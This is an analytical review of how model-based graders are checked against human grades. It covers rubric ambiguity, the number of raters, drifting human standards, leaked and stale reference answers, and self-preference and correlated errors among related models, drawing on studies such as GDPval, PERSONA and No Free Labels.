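One reason for the difference is that experts who know grading is subjective can accept a score they would not have given. Another is that seeing a grade first can sway people, as GPT-4's reasoning swayed some of the MT-Bench voters. Either way, a 96% approval rate is weak evidence that the scores were close. The study claims only that the automatic scores move in the same direction as the human ones, and warns against reading the results as exact agreement.

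The independent rubrics made this a harder test than most. Human graders usually receive the same rubric as the model, so if the rubric rewards the wrong things, both make the same mistakes and their agreement stays high.

### Graders that also took the test

MiniMax-M2.7, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, both graded answers and was itself evaluated in *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026). *PAST-Bench* tested whether personal agents serve a user better when they can keep memories and procedures between sessions. Each agent did the same tasks with and without access to what it had saved. Seven models ran in an agent framework called Hermes, and MiniMax-M2.7 also ran in several other frameworks. Code graded the tasks that could be checked from logs, and MiniMax-M2.7 graded open-ended answers from 0 to 1 against a rubric.

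Two of the researchers checked the grader by scoring 48 answers themselves, 12 for each of the four abilities in the benchmark. They used the same rubric and evidence as the grader, and did not know the model, the condition, the grader's score or each other's scores.

| Comparison | Identical | Within 0.25 | Within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 83.3% | 97.9% | |
| Grader and human average | | 68.8% | 91.7% |

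A margin of 0.25 allows an error of a quarter of the scale in either direction, so the test was not demanding, but the grader still fell outside the margin on 15 of the 48 answers. On four of those, it was off by more than half the scale. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 68.8% is wide, running from about 55% to 80%, but even the upper end is well below the human figure.

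Whether such errors matter depends on what the benchmark compares. Random errors largely average out over many tasks, but a consistent preference for one model does not. Xue and colleagues' main result is the gain from saved experience, the difference between a model's scores with and without it. If MiniMax-M2.7 gave its own answers a constant bonus, the bonus would cancel out in the subtraction. It would also cancel out in the comparison of frameworks, where MiniMax-M2.7 wrote every answer.

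A bonus for MiniMax-M2.7 would not cancel out in a comparison of the models' raw scores. With saved experience, MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.66, the lowest of the seven, while GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.75. Any bonus was therefore too small to raise MiniMax-M2.7 above the other models. A smaller one is still possible, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were only 0.01 ahead. The check on 48 answers can't settle this because it combines MiniMax-M2.7's answers with the other models' answers in one figure.

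Two other evaluated models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, worked through coding agents to generate the tasks, grading rules and expected results, which three of the researchers then checked. If those rules favour a particular way of working, comparing the grader with people who apply the same rules won't reveal it.

Xue and colleagues describe the agreement as useful but imperfect. They use the grader because it scales, but say it is no substitute for human judgement. They also note that they tried only one grader and one prompt.

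*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes another benchmark, Prophet Arena, in which models forecast real events that people were betting on in a prediction market, such as the results of sports matches. The team scored the forecasts against the actual outcomes and used a model-based grader, Claude Sonnet 4, only for the reasoning behind them. The grader gave scores from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including the use of sources and the recognition of uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the 11 models and settings whose reasoning it graded.

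Yang and colleagues had human raters score 170 randomly chosen pieces of reasoning with the same rubric the grader used, without seeing the model's name or the grader's scores. The grader's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.42 points. On every criterion, more than 94% of the human ratings were within one point of the grader's. The researchers concluded that the grader and the humans were tightly aligned.

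*PatientAgentBench* allowed a difference of one point in either direction, which is generous on a five-point scale. Suppose that human raters gave a 2 to 5% of the answers, a 3 to 35%, a 4 to 50% and a 5 to 10%. A grader that gave every answer a 4 would be within one point of the humans 95% of the time, with an average error of only 0.55 points. The real grader's average error was 0.42, which is only somewhat better. How good that result is depends on how widely the actual human scores were spread and how closely two human raters would have agreed.

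The grades can also be checked against the outcomes of the forecast events. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked its own reasoning eighth of the 11, and it came seventh by forecast accuracy, which no model graded. The accuracy measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. Across all 11, the rankings by reasoning and by accuracy have a Spearman correlation of about 0.89. These results don't prove that the grades were fair, since a model can reason well and still be unlucky. But they give no sign that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself, and they suggest that the grades measured more than style.

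### Correlation as an answer to circularity

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explicitly offer the human check in *PERSONA* as an answer to circularity. They use the term for the risk that a grader's biases, or its alignment with the evaluated model, lead it away from human judgement. Their method changes a model's personality by adding vectors to its internal activations while it writes. They extracted one vector for each of ten traits, such as outgoing, careless or calm, and had GPT-4.1-mini grade how strongly the model's answers showed the trait.

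Three experts with doctorates in AI and sociology rated 200 answers on a scale of 1 to 5, with 20 answers for each trait. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same answers with the same rubric. Feng and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between each grader's scores and the experts' average, which measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one set of scores is plotted against the other. The correlation ranged from 0.87 to 0.94 across the traits and averaged 0.91 for both graders. The average scores were nearly the same, at 3.28 for each grader and 3.29 for the experts, so neither grader was too lenient or too harsh overall.

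These correlations are less demanding than they look because of how the team chose the answers. The 20 answers for each trait came from five questions at four strengths of steering, from suppressing the trait to amplifying it strongly. Suppose that the experts' scores average 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 at the four strengths and vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. A grader that gives each answer the average score for its strength, and so cannot tell any two answers at the same strength apart, has the following correlation with the experts:

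r = √(variance between strengths / total variance) = √(1.25 / 1.50) ≈ 0.91

This equals the average that Feng and colleagues report. Their graders may well have done better than this imaginary one at each strength, but that would show up in a correlation within each strength, not in a single correlation over all four.

Steering strength probably does not fully explain the grader's correlations with the experts. In an earlier experiment with the same vectors, steering barely changed the grader's scores for self-interest, which stayed between 5 and 21 out of 100. The correlations with the experts for that trait were still 0.89 and 0.90. However, with only 20 answers per trait, each correlation is uncertain. For a correlation of 0.91, the approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.78 to 0.96, and it would be wider if answers to the same question tend to be similar.

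The evaluated models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and the two graders came from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4.1-mini therefore had no obvious shared lineage with the models it graded, and the study had little chance of observing self-preference. GPT-4.1-mini was more closely related to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had rewritten a standard personality questionnaire as the scenarios used in the test. The experts used the resulting questions and rubric, so their ratings couldn't reveal a fault in either.

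The human check also doesn't cover the study's best-known number. Feng and colleagues report that their method scored 9.60 on an outside test, PersonalityBench, almost matching the 9.61 of a model with extra training. GPT-4o graded that test with a different prompt, whereas the human check compared the experts' ratings with those of GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Feng and colleagues conclude that their grader is a reliable proxy for expert judgement. The experts' ratings are independent evidence, and they concern answers from the steered model itself. They are good evidence against the charge of self-certification for GPT-4.1-mini on the adapted questionnaire, but much weaker evidence that every model-based score in the study is reliable.

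Feng and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade one set of answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The three models' scores were usually within two or three points of each other, which the team took as strong evidence that the scores were objective. But *Agreement Without Alignment* found that agreement between model graders doesn't guarantee agreement with people.

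The choice of rating scale can affect measured agreement as much as the choice of answers. *RECITE* (2026) used GPT-4o to grade revised eligibility criteria for clinical trials. Ten experts rated 160 held-out items, which gave 200 pairs of human and machine ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the experts was 0.69, within the range of 0.53 to 0.82 found between experts. When the ratings were reduced to whether a revision was acceptable, kappa fell to 0.29.

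The weighted kappa penalizes small errors less because it weights each error by the square of its size, so a miss by one point counts a sixteenth as much as a miss by four. *RECITE* adopted the 0–4 scale as its main measure because a yes/no verdict discards partial agreement. That is reasonable for comparing systems, but a hospital deciding whether it can use a revised rule needs the yes/no verdict. The evidence for that is weak because the reported spread around the 0.29 was almost as large as the value itself.

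### Which systems the human grades covered

In *GDPval*, PAST-Bench, Prophet Arena and *PERSONA*, people graded answers from the systems being evaluated, so the sample could include the grader's errors on those systems.

Of the four, only OpenAI reported agreement separately for each evaluated model and found a weakness linked to models related to the grader. Yang and colleagues broke their results down by criterion, Feng and colleagues by trait, and Xue and colleagues not at all. The last three approaches can hide a differential bias. Suppose a grader is within one point of the humans on 98% of nine models' answers but only 70% of a tenth model's. If each model wrote the same number of answers, the overall figure would still be above 95%.

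Small samples make it difficult to measure a grader's error separately for each model. Prophet Arena's 170 pieces of reasoning, if spread evenly, would give about 15 for each of the 11 models and settings. The grader's average error for one model on one criterion would then be uncertain by 0.2 points or more. The eight models with the best overall scores were within 0.31 points of each other on the use of sources, so a bias large enough to change their order could go undetected.

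Anyone who cites a grader's published agreement with humans for a later model is also relying on past human grades, even though those grades were new when the researchers collected them. OpenAI put its grader online for other developers to use, but the expert grades behind the 65.7% agreement concern models from 2025 or earlier. The same issue arises with Prophet Arena, which adds 20 events a day and can add new models at any time.

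| Evaluation | Grader | Answers that people graded | Agreement | Shared lineage | What the researchers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | A model trained by OpenAI, based on GPT-5 | Work on 208 professional tasks by the evaluated models | Average agreement 65.7%, against 70.8% between experts | GPT-5 and other OpenAI models were evaluated | Faster and cheaper than experts, but not a full substitute |
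| Xue and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.7 | 48 answers from the evaluated agents | Within 0.25 of the human average on 68.8%; two humans within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% | The grader was an evaluated model | Useful but imperfect; no substitute for human judgement |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 170 pieces of reasoning from the evaluated models | Average difference 0.42 points; over 94% within one point on a 1–5 scale | The grader was an evaluated model | Tightly aligned with human ratings |
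| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a comparison | 200 answers at four steering strengths | Pearson correlation of 0.87 to 0.94 for each trait | None obvious with the evaluated models; GPT-4o adapted the questions | Reliable proxy for experts, which addresses circularity |

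## What earlier human grades can and cannot certify

A published agreement figure measures how closely one version of a grader matched particular people's grades on particular answers. An evaluator who cites the figure for a new system assumes that those people graded well and without help from a model, and that the grader will treat the new answers much as it treated the old ones.

### Rubrics that allow more than one right grade

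Two competent people can follow the same rubric and still give different grades. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from a study in which nine practitioners tried EvalGen, a tool for building graders. They were grading the extraction of entity names from tweets, and everyone had a criterion against entities with hashtags in the output. One person interpreted this as excluding a brand written as "#Nike" entirely, while another wanted "Nike" to appear without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the hash character and matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

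Rating indeterminacy occurs when a rubric permits several reasonable grades for one answer. Most validation sets don't show it, because each human rater has to choose one grade and the evaluator then merges those choices into a single "gold" label. A model grader that chooses a different reasonable grade loses credit, which can lead the evaluator to pick the wrong grader.

Suppose a rubric requires answers to explain their reasoning, and 40 of 100 answers do so in a single sentence. The rubric doesn't specify whether one sentence is enough. When forced to choose, most people pass these 40, so the gold label is a pass. Grader A also passes all 40 but misgrades 10 of the 60 clear answers. Grader B grades all 60 clear answers correctly but fails 30 of the 40 unclear ones.

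| | Mistakes on clear-cut answers | Matches the gold label | Gives a reasonable grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 10 of 60 | 90% | 90% |
| Grader B | 0 of 60 | 70% | 100% |

Grader A scores better against the gold labels, although it made all the real mistakes. To avoid this, evaluators can ask people to mark every grade they consider reasonable. These grades form a response set for each answer, and a grader earns credit for any grade in the set. In experiments with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, graders selected with the usual forced-choice check performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

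Response sets are not always the better standard. Grader B's pass rate would be 30 points below the human one, so grader A is still better for predicting how people would vote. Grader B could also distort a comparison between two systems if one writes more one-sentence explanations than the other.

Past human grades seldom come with response sets, and the votes alone are not enough to reconstruct them. A two-to-one split may mean that the rubric is ambiguous or that one person made a mistake.

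### How many people graded each answer

Disagreement between people limits how often any grader can match their judgements. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which re-runs political science studies with automated scorers, calculated this limit for 140 pairs of statements that people had judged more than once. Two judgements of the same pair agreed 75.2% of the time. When two people disagree about a pair, a scorer can match only one of them, so no scorer could have matched more than 87.1% of the judgements. One scorer, JEV, matched 80.1%. That is higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other, but a scorer can achieve this just by following the majority.

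Passing the usual test, which is to agree with people as well as they agree with each other, means very little if the people hardly agree. In the astronomy pilot in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items from abstracts, with a κ of 0.17 between them. Every model agreed with the professionals slightly better than the non-expert did, so all the models would have passed. The paper concludes that no grader, human or model, can be validated against such labels. Two frontier models from different vendors reached a κ of 0.60 with each other, but this may only mean that they read the abstracts in a similar way.

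Even rare human mistakes can badly distort measured specificity when there are few bad answers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are good, and the human grader misgrades 5% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. The human then fails 45 good answers and 95 bad ones. Of those 140, a perfect grader fails only the 95 bad ones, so its measured specificity is 95/140, or 68%, and it appears to pass about a third of the bad answers.

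Grading more answers in the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias. Having more people grade each answer would reduce that bias. If three people grade each answer independently and the majority decides, the human error rate falls from 5% to about 0.7%, and the perfect grader's measured specificity rises to 94%.

*PainterBench* (2026), which has people rate drawings for creativity and recognizability, derives the number of raters from a target. If ρ₁ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

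ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

Reaching a reliability of 0.75 therefore takes at least 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁ raters. If ρ₁ is 0.39, the correlation for creativity in an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, five raters are enough. If it is 0.2, it takes 12. *PainterBench* ran a pilot on 30 drawings, planned for the low end of its estimates, and settled on 12 raters per drawing. Rating recognizability alone would have taken eight.

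Most AI benchmarks use three to five raters per item. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes how Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology tested whether that is enough. The researchers built a simulator from five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They generated ratings for two models, made one model worse by a known amount, and checked which combinations of items and raters reliably detected the difference. Capturing the range of human opinion generally took more than ten raters per item. About 1,000 ratings in total were often enough, but only if they were split correctly between items and raters.

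The best way to split a fixed rating budget between items and raters depends on the measure. Many items with a few raters each work best if the evaluator only compares a model's output with the majority vote, while fewer items with many more raters work better for comparing the whole spread of opinion. This helps explain why earlier advice conflicts. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be the best use of a fixed budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating each on twice as many documents gave steadier results than two ratings each. But the second study had only three ratings per item, so it could not test the effect of ten or 100.

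Raters also have habits, so a strict person who grades 200 answers will grade all of them strictly. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included this in its simulations, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset about chatbot safety.

These budget studies all concern comparisons between two systems, so having "more than ten" doesn't show that a validation set is adequate. Mistakes in the human ratings affect both systems and partly cancel out in a comparison, but they don't cancel out when an evaluator estimates a grader's specificity. With past human grades, someone else also chose the number of raters for another purpose. If the dataset contains only the merged labels, the evaluator can't calculate how well the raters agreed.

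### When people change their standards

The practitioners who tried EvalGen changed their minds about what counted as a good output while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people at first failed any output in which even one extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

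One person twice failed an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. This preserved a standard the grader no longer held, although consistency is normally desirable in a validation set.

Criteria drift matters for old grades because graders' standards depended on the outputs they had seen. People who graded the chatbots of 2023 may have passed an answer because it was good for a chatbot of that time, and a model-based grader that matches their grades applies the same standard. If people have since become stricter, the model-based grader will pass answers that they would now fail, so its specificity will be lower by today's standard than on the old grades.

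Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer grading would have stopped the drift, because the practitioners changed their criteria in response to the outputs, and new outputs keep coming. They recommend that evaluators consider asking for new grades whenever the outputs change. But their evidence comes from nine people and one task, and they did not measure how many grades would have changed.

An evaluator can check whether the grading standard has changed by having people re-grade a sample of the old answers without seeing the old grades. Some disagreement is expected even if the standard is the same. But if the new graders disagree with the old ones much more than the old ones disagreed with each other, the standard has probably changed.

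### Errors and grades that people took from models

People can miss the same errors as models, especially in fluent text. The examiners in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* found serious legal errors in professional-looking judgments, but they were experienced judges and members of the appeal chamber. Most validation sets rely on people with less expertise, and the exam does not show how many errors they would have missed.

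Mistakes in well-written answers can remain in public data for years. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench. Fifteen had a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning, even though MT-Bench gives these references to the grader by default. This doesn't measure how often human graders miss errors, because it is unclear how many people had checked the references before.

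Errors that humans and the grader both miss raise the measured specificity. Suppose 30 of 100 bad answers contain fluent errors that both the humans and the grader miss. The humans then mark only 70 answers as bad. If the grader also marks 63 of those 70 as bad, its measured specificity is 90%, but its true specificity is 63%. This is the opposite of the earlier calculation, where random human mistakes made a perfect grader look poor. Adding more human graders won't help if they all miss the same errors.

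Human graders may also consult a model. If a grader pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the dataset records a model's grade as a human one, and the check partly compares one model with another. Krumdick and colleagues let their annotators use outside resources but not chatbots, a ban that is hard to enforce when people work remotely. Grades from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are least likely to have this problem, but they cover the systems least like today's.

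A model can influence people more openly when they see its grade or reasoning, as GPT-4 influenced some MT-Bench voters. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people asked to correct a model's grades tend to start approving them without checking.

*BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for legal briefs, shows that approval of a grader's scores is hard to interpret. Its grader scored summaries of legal arguments from 1 to 5 and justified each score. In a small study, people then rated the grader's scores and those of human assessors. The grader received an average rating of 4.6, while individual human assessors received averages of 2.4 to 4.2. On a second task, completing an argument, the grader received 4.9 and the humans 3.1 to 4.3.

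*BriefMe* takes this as a sign that the grader is more reliable than the human assessors. It may be, since one hurried expert is not a high standard. However, approving a score is easier than arriving at one, and a well-written justification can win approval for a mediocre score. Past human grades have the same weakness if they were made by correcting or approving a model's output, and a dataset's description may not mention this.

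### What changes between the old answers and the new

Even sound and independent human grades describe only the answers that people graded, and a model grader's measured sensitivity and specificity are averages over those answers. Suppose a grader catches 95% of obvious errors but only 20% of subtle ones. If 80% of the bad answers in the validation set contain obvious errors and the rest contain subtle ones, the grader's specificity is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80. If only 30% of a newer system's bad answers contain obvious errors, the grader's specificity on that system is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.425.

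The grader has not changed, and the published figure still describes the old answers. But the grader now passes more than half of the bad answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for such differences by letting the grader's error rates vary between regions of the outputs.

| What changes | How the grader's errors can change |
|---|---|
| Kinds of error | Specificity falls if more of the bad answers contain errors that the grader misses |
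| Difficulty | The grader may pass plausible wrong answers to questions it can't solve, or fail correct answers that differ from its own |
| Length and style | A grader that favours long answers passes more bad ones as answers get longer |
| Grader's version | An update can make the grader stricter, which lowers sensitivity, or more lenient, which lowers specificity |
| Old grades in the training data | Both rates are higher on the old answers than on new ones |

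Newer systems may also be harder to grade because their answers are of similar quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared human and model-based grading of long research answers. Agreement between people and the grader was highest for the two most distinct systems, but fell below the agreement between people when only the best systems were included. All these systems date from the same period, so this is indirect evidence about later generations. Still, a figure from a mixture of weak and strong systems will probably overstate agreement for a comparison of two strong ones.

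Changes in answer length can have a similar effect, because some graders favour long answers more than people do, as in the Rwandan study of health advice. Suppose a grader passes 10% of bad short answers and 40% of bad long ones. If the share of long answers among the bad ones rises from 20% to 80%, specificity falls from 84% to 66%. Better systems do not necessarily write longer answers, so the evaluator has to compare lengths in each case.

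An evaluator who switches to a newer grader may know only how often an older one agreed with people. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) used Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o as graders. It cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 agreed with people on dialogue quality 65.74% of the time, as a caution against assuming that models share human criteria. The newer models might be expected to do better, but according to the paper, no known follow-up experiment had confirmed this. A newer model can also be stricter or more lenient, which would change sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. Rerunning the new grader on the old answers would have shown at least whether this had happened, without new human grades.

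A rerun is less informative if the old grades have leaked into the new grader's training data. The public datasets for *No Free Labels* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, include the questions, the models' answers and the experts' verdicts, so any developer can train on them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that graders trained on human evaluations inherit their biases and inconsistencies. A grader trained on the old grades could therefore score well on them partly by repeating the human graders' mistakes.

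### Questions that the grader cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues measured the effect of difficulty directly. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and each question took about an hour to write, edit and verify. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected the faulty reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, for a total of 1,200 answers. Three annotators judged each answer as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and a single error made the whole answer incorrect.

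All three experts gave the same definite verdict on 54% of the answers. The researchers left out the 14% that had no consensus or a consensus of "not sure". Excluding these answers makes the human standard less ambiguous, but the agreement figures then cover only the answers that experts could settle.

Five of the six models then served as graders. Each had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from the ones it got wrong. They tested each grader with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The κ values for GPT-4o were as follows.

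| Task and question type | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the correct answer of two, on questions GPT-4o got right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choosing the correct answer of two, on questions GPT-4o got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Grading one answer, on questions GPT-4o got right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grading one answer, on questions GPT-4o got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

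Without a human-written answer, GPT-4o graded far worse on the questions it had got wrong. Giving it its own answer to compare with made its grading of those questions slightly worse, since that answer was wrong. The human-written answer raised κ on those questions to above 0.8 in both tasks. The effect was similar for the other graders. When Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, chose between two answers to questions it had got wrong, it did slightly worse than chance (a κ of −0.08), but it reached 0.75 with the human-written answer.

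The agreement figures partly depend on the set-up, because the annotators saw the same human-written reference answers as the grader. For the finance questions, the annotators also came from the group that had written those answers. If a reference answer was wrong, the annotators and the grader could make the same mistake and still agree. There were probably few such cases, since the professionals had verified the reference answers.

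The reference helped mainly because it was correct, not because a human had written it. The researchers compared several kinds of reference across all five graders on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference given to the grader | κ with the experts |
|---|---|
| Human-written answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which experts had judged correct | 0.61 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
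| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written answer edited to contain an error | 0.21 |

A slightly wrong reference was therefore worse than none. This matters because some old reference answers go out of date. When an accounting rule or a recommended dose changes, a grader using the old reference will start to fail correct answers, which lowers its sensitivity.

Krumdick and colleagues also found that graders accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The usual explanation is self-preference, but at least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. When a model grades its own wrong answer, the question is always one it got wrong. Other models' wrong answers include some to questions the grader got right, where it grades better. Both explanations fit the finding that the gap was largest without a reference or with the grader's own answer as the reference, and that a human-written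 reference reduced it.

All the graders date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones can probably answer many of the questions that GPT-4o got wrong. But evaluators keep moving to harder questions, so the problem may recur. Before relying on an old agreement figure, an evaluator can have the grader answer both the old questions and the new ones. If it gets 90% of the old questions right but only 50% of the new ones, the old figure is weak evidence of how well it will grade the new ones without a reference answer.

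### Criteria that may stay valid for years

Some criteria are so narrow that most of these objections barely apply. One might be whether an answer names a particular drug, or whether a figure falls within a stated tolerance. On such items in *MKA*, two people almost always gave the same verdict. The right verdict is rarely unclear, and people have little reason to change their standards. The grader doesn't need to solve the problem itself, because the rubric already contains the answer. Krumdick and colleagues, whose questions call for long answers, cite earlier work in which graders agreed closely with people on short answers. An old validation of a grader on such items could stay accurate through several generations of systems.

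This reply probably holds for many factual checks, but it covers fewer uses of model-based graders than it seems to. The practitioners in the EvalGen study wanted ordinary code to check word counts, formats and required phrases, and a model to judge fuzzier criteria. The reply therefore works best for criteria between these two kinds, where the wording can vary but the meaning is clear, such as whether an answer tells the patient to stop taking a drug before surgery.

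Even these criteria can become harder to apply as answers change. An instruction is harder to find in a 20-page report than in a paragraph, and a long report may give it on one page and contradict it on another. A grader checked only on short answers might miss the contradiction and pass the report.

To show that old grades remain valid for a criterion, researchers would have to keep one version of the grader fixed and have people grade answers from several successive generations of systems. They would report sensitivity and specificity separately for each generation, because overall agreement can stay high even when one of them falls. People would also re-grade some of the oldest answers, so that a change in human standards would not be mistaken for a change in the grader. If both rates stayed within a margin chosen in advance, researchers could continue to rely on the old validation for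 that criterion.

Such a series would require a lot of human grading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 95% to 85%, researchers need about 140 bad answers from each generation. If a system passes 90% of the time, people have to grade about 1,400 of its answers to find that many bad ones. If it passes 98% of the time, they have to grade about 7,000.

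## How shared training lineage produces shared errors

The sensitivity and specificity measured on old answers may not hold for answers from a new system related to the grader. Most research on this concerns self-preference, a grader's tendency to score its own answers or those from related models higher than equally good answers from others. But a shared lineage can bias the grades even without self-preference.

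### Four mechanisms

The simplest mechanism is a shared gap in knowledge. Two models that learned from the same data may lack the same facts, so the grader passes a wrong answer that it would have given itself. An experimenter can isolate this mechanism by having the grader grade wrong answers from unrelated systems, including some that match its own wrong answer and some that don't. If missing knowledge is the cause, the matching answers will pass more often, and giving the grader a correct reference answer will remove most of the difference.

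Related models may also have learned the same preferences for an answer's length, headings and tone. An experimenter can test this by training two copies of one model on answers from two different teacher models, then checking whether each teacher grades its own student's answers higher than the other student's. If shared style causes this bias, rewriting the answers in a neutral style without changing their content should shrink it.

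A third possibility is that the grader recognizes its own text and scores it higher for that reason. Testing this requires changing whether the grader takes the text to be its own while keeping the text the same, for example by attaching true or false author labels.

Finally, the grader may prefer text with low perplexity, which means text that the model finds predictable. A model's own writing has low perplexity almost by definition. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) presents this preference as the main explanation of self-preference. A clean test would use pairs of equally good answers by other systems, one with lower perplexity than the other. If the grader favours the lower-perplexity answer as strongly as it favours its own, authorship has no additional effect. None of the experiments below varies perplexity alone, so they can't separate its effect from that of a shared idea of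 good writing.

### How often models make the same mistake

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest place to look for shared gaps, because style plays no part in the answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both missed a question. They used published answers from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

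Every HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both chose a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and average agreement there was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and unrelated models (or people) would also choose them more often.

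The researchers also estimated how agreement depends on the pair. Adding up their regression coefficients gives these rates.

| Pair of models | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Same company, average accuracy | 62% | 46% |
| Same company and same base architecture, average accuracy | not estimated | 54% |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 74% | 45% |

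On Hugging Face, lineage matters more than accuracy. On HELM, a shared company adds only two points, while high accuracy adds 14. The HELM figures may understate the effect of lineage, because the researchers had no consistent data on the architecture of those models, many of which are proprietary. But the high rate of shared errors among accurate models from different companies is a reason to doubt that choosing a grader from a rival developer solves the problem.

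*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found a similar rise when comparing each of 130 models only with models from other developers, so companies training new models on their own earlier ones can't explain that rise.

Models from different companies can also have an undisclosed connection. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two, but independently built models seem very unlikely to share so many errors.

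More recent models still share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied across questions and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. When all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, the mistake may be in the answer key.

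### From the same mistakes to higher grades

Kim and colleagues then used each company's most accurate model on HELM as a grader. They treated its answers as the answer key and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. The graders inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the grader's company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

Suppose a grader answers 80% of the questions correctly and a system answers 60% correctly. Both are right on 58% of the questions and both are wrong on 18%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, and the grader marks answers correct when they match its own, it scores the system at 58 + 0.6 × 18 = 68.8%, almost nine points too high.

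Closely related models gain more. In the Hugging Face data, the rate of identical mistakes is 40% for unrelated models and 54% for closely related ones, a difference that would add about 2.5 points in this example. Closely related models probably also miss more of the same questions, which would add to the inflation.

The experiment isolates shared gaps in knowledge well because it doesn't involve style, recognition or preference. But it probably exaggerates the effect of those gaps on ordinary grading, because it uses a fixed answer key. A grader that reads a full answer can sometimes follow a correct argument that it would not have produced itself.

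*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* first measured how similar each grader was to each evaluated system, then had the graders read the answers. It measured similarity with CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which uses the formula for Cohen's kappa with c_obs in place of p_o (observed agreement) and c_exp in place of p_e (chance agreement).

To find c_obs, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that the two models gave to each option, added up the products for each question, and averaged over all questions. The result is the chance that the models would agree if each picked its answer according to its own probabilities. c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has *n* options, then

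c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

If two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, the agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a CAPA of (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25. Two accurate models therefore don't get a high CAPA merely because both are usually right, and different wrong answers count as disagreement.

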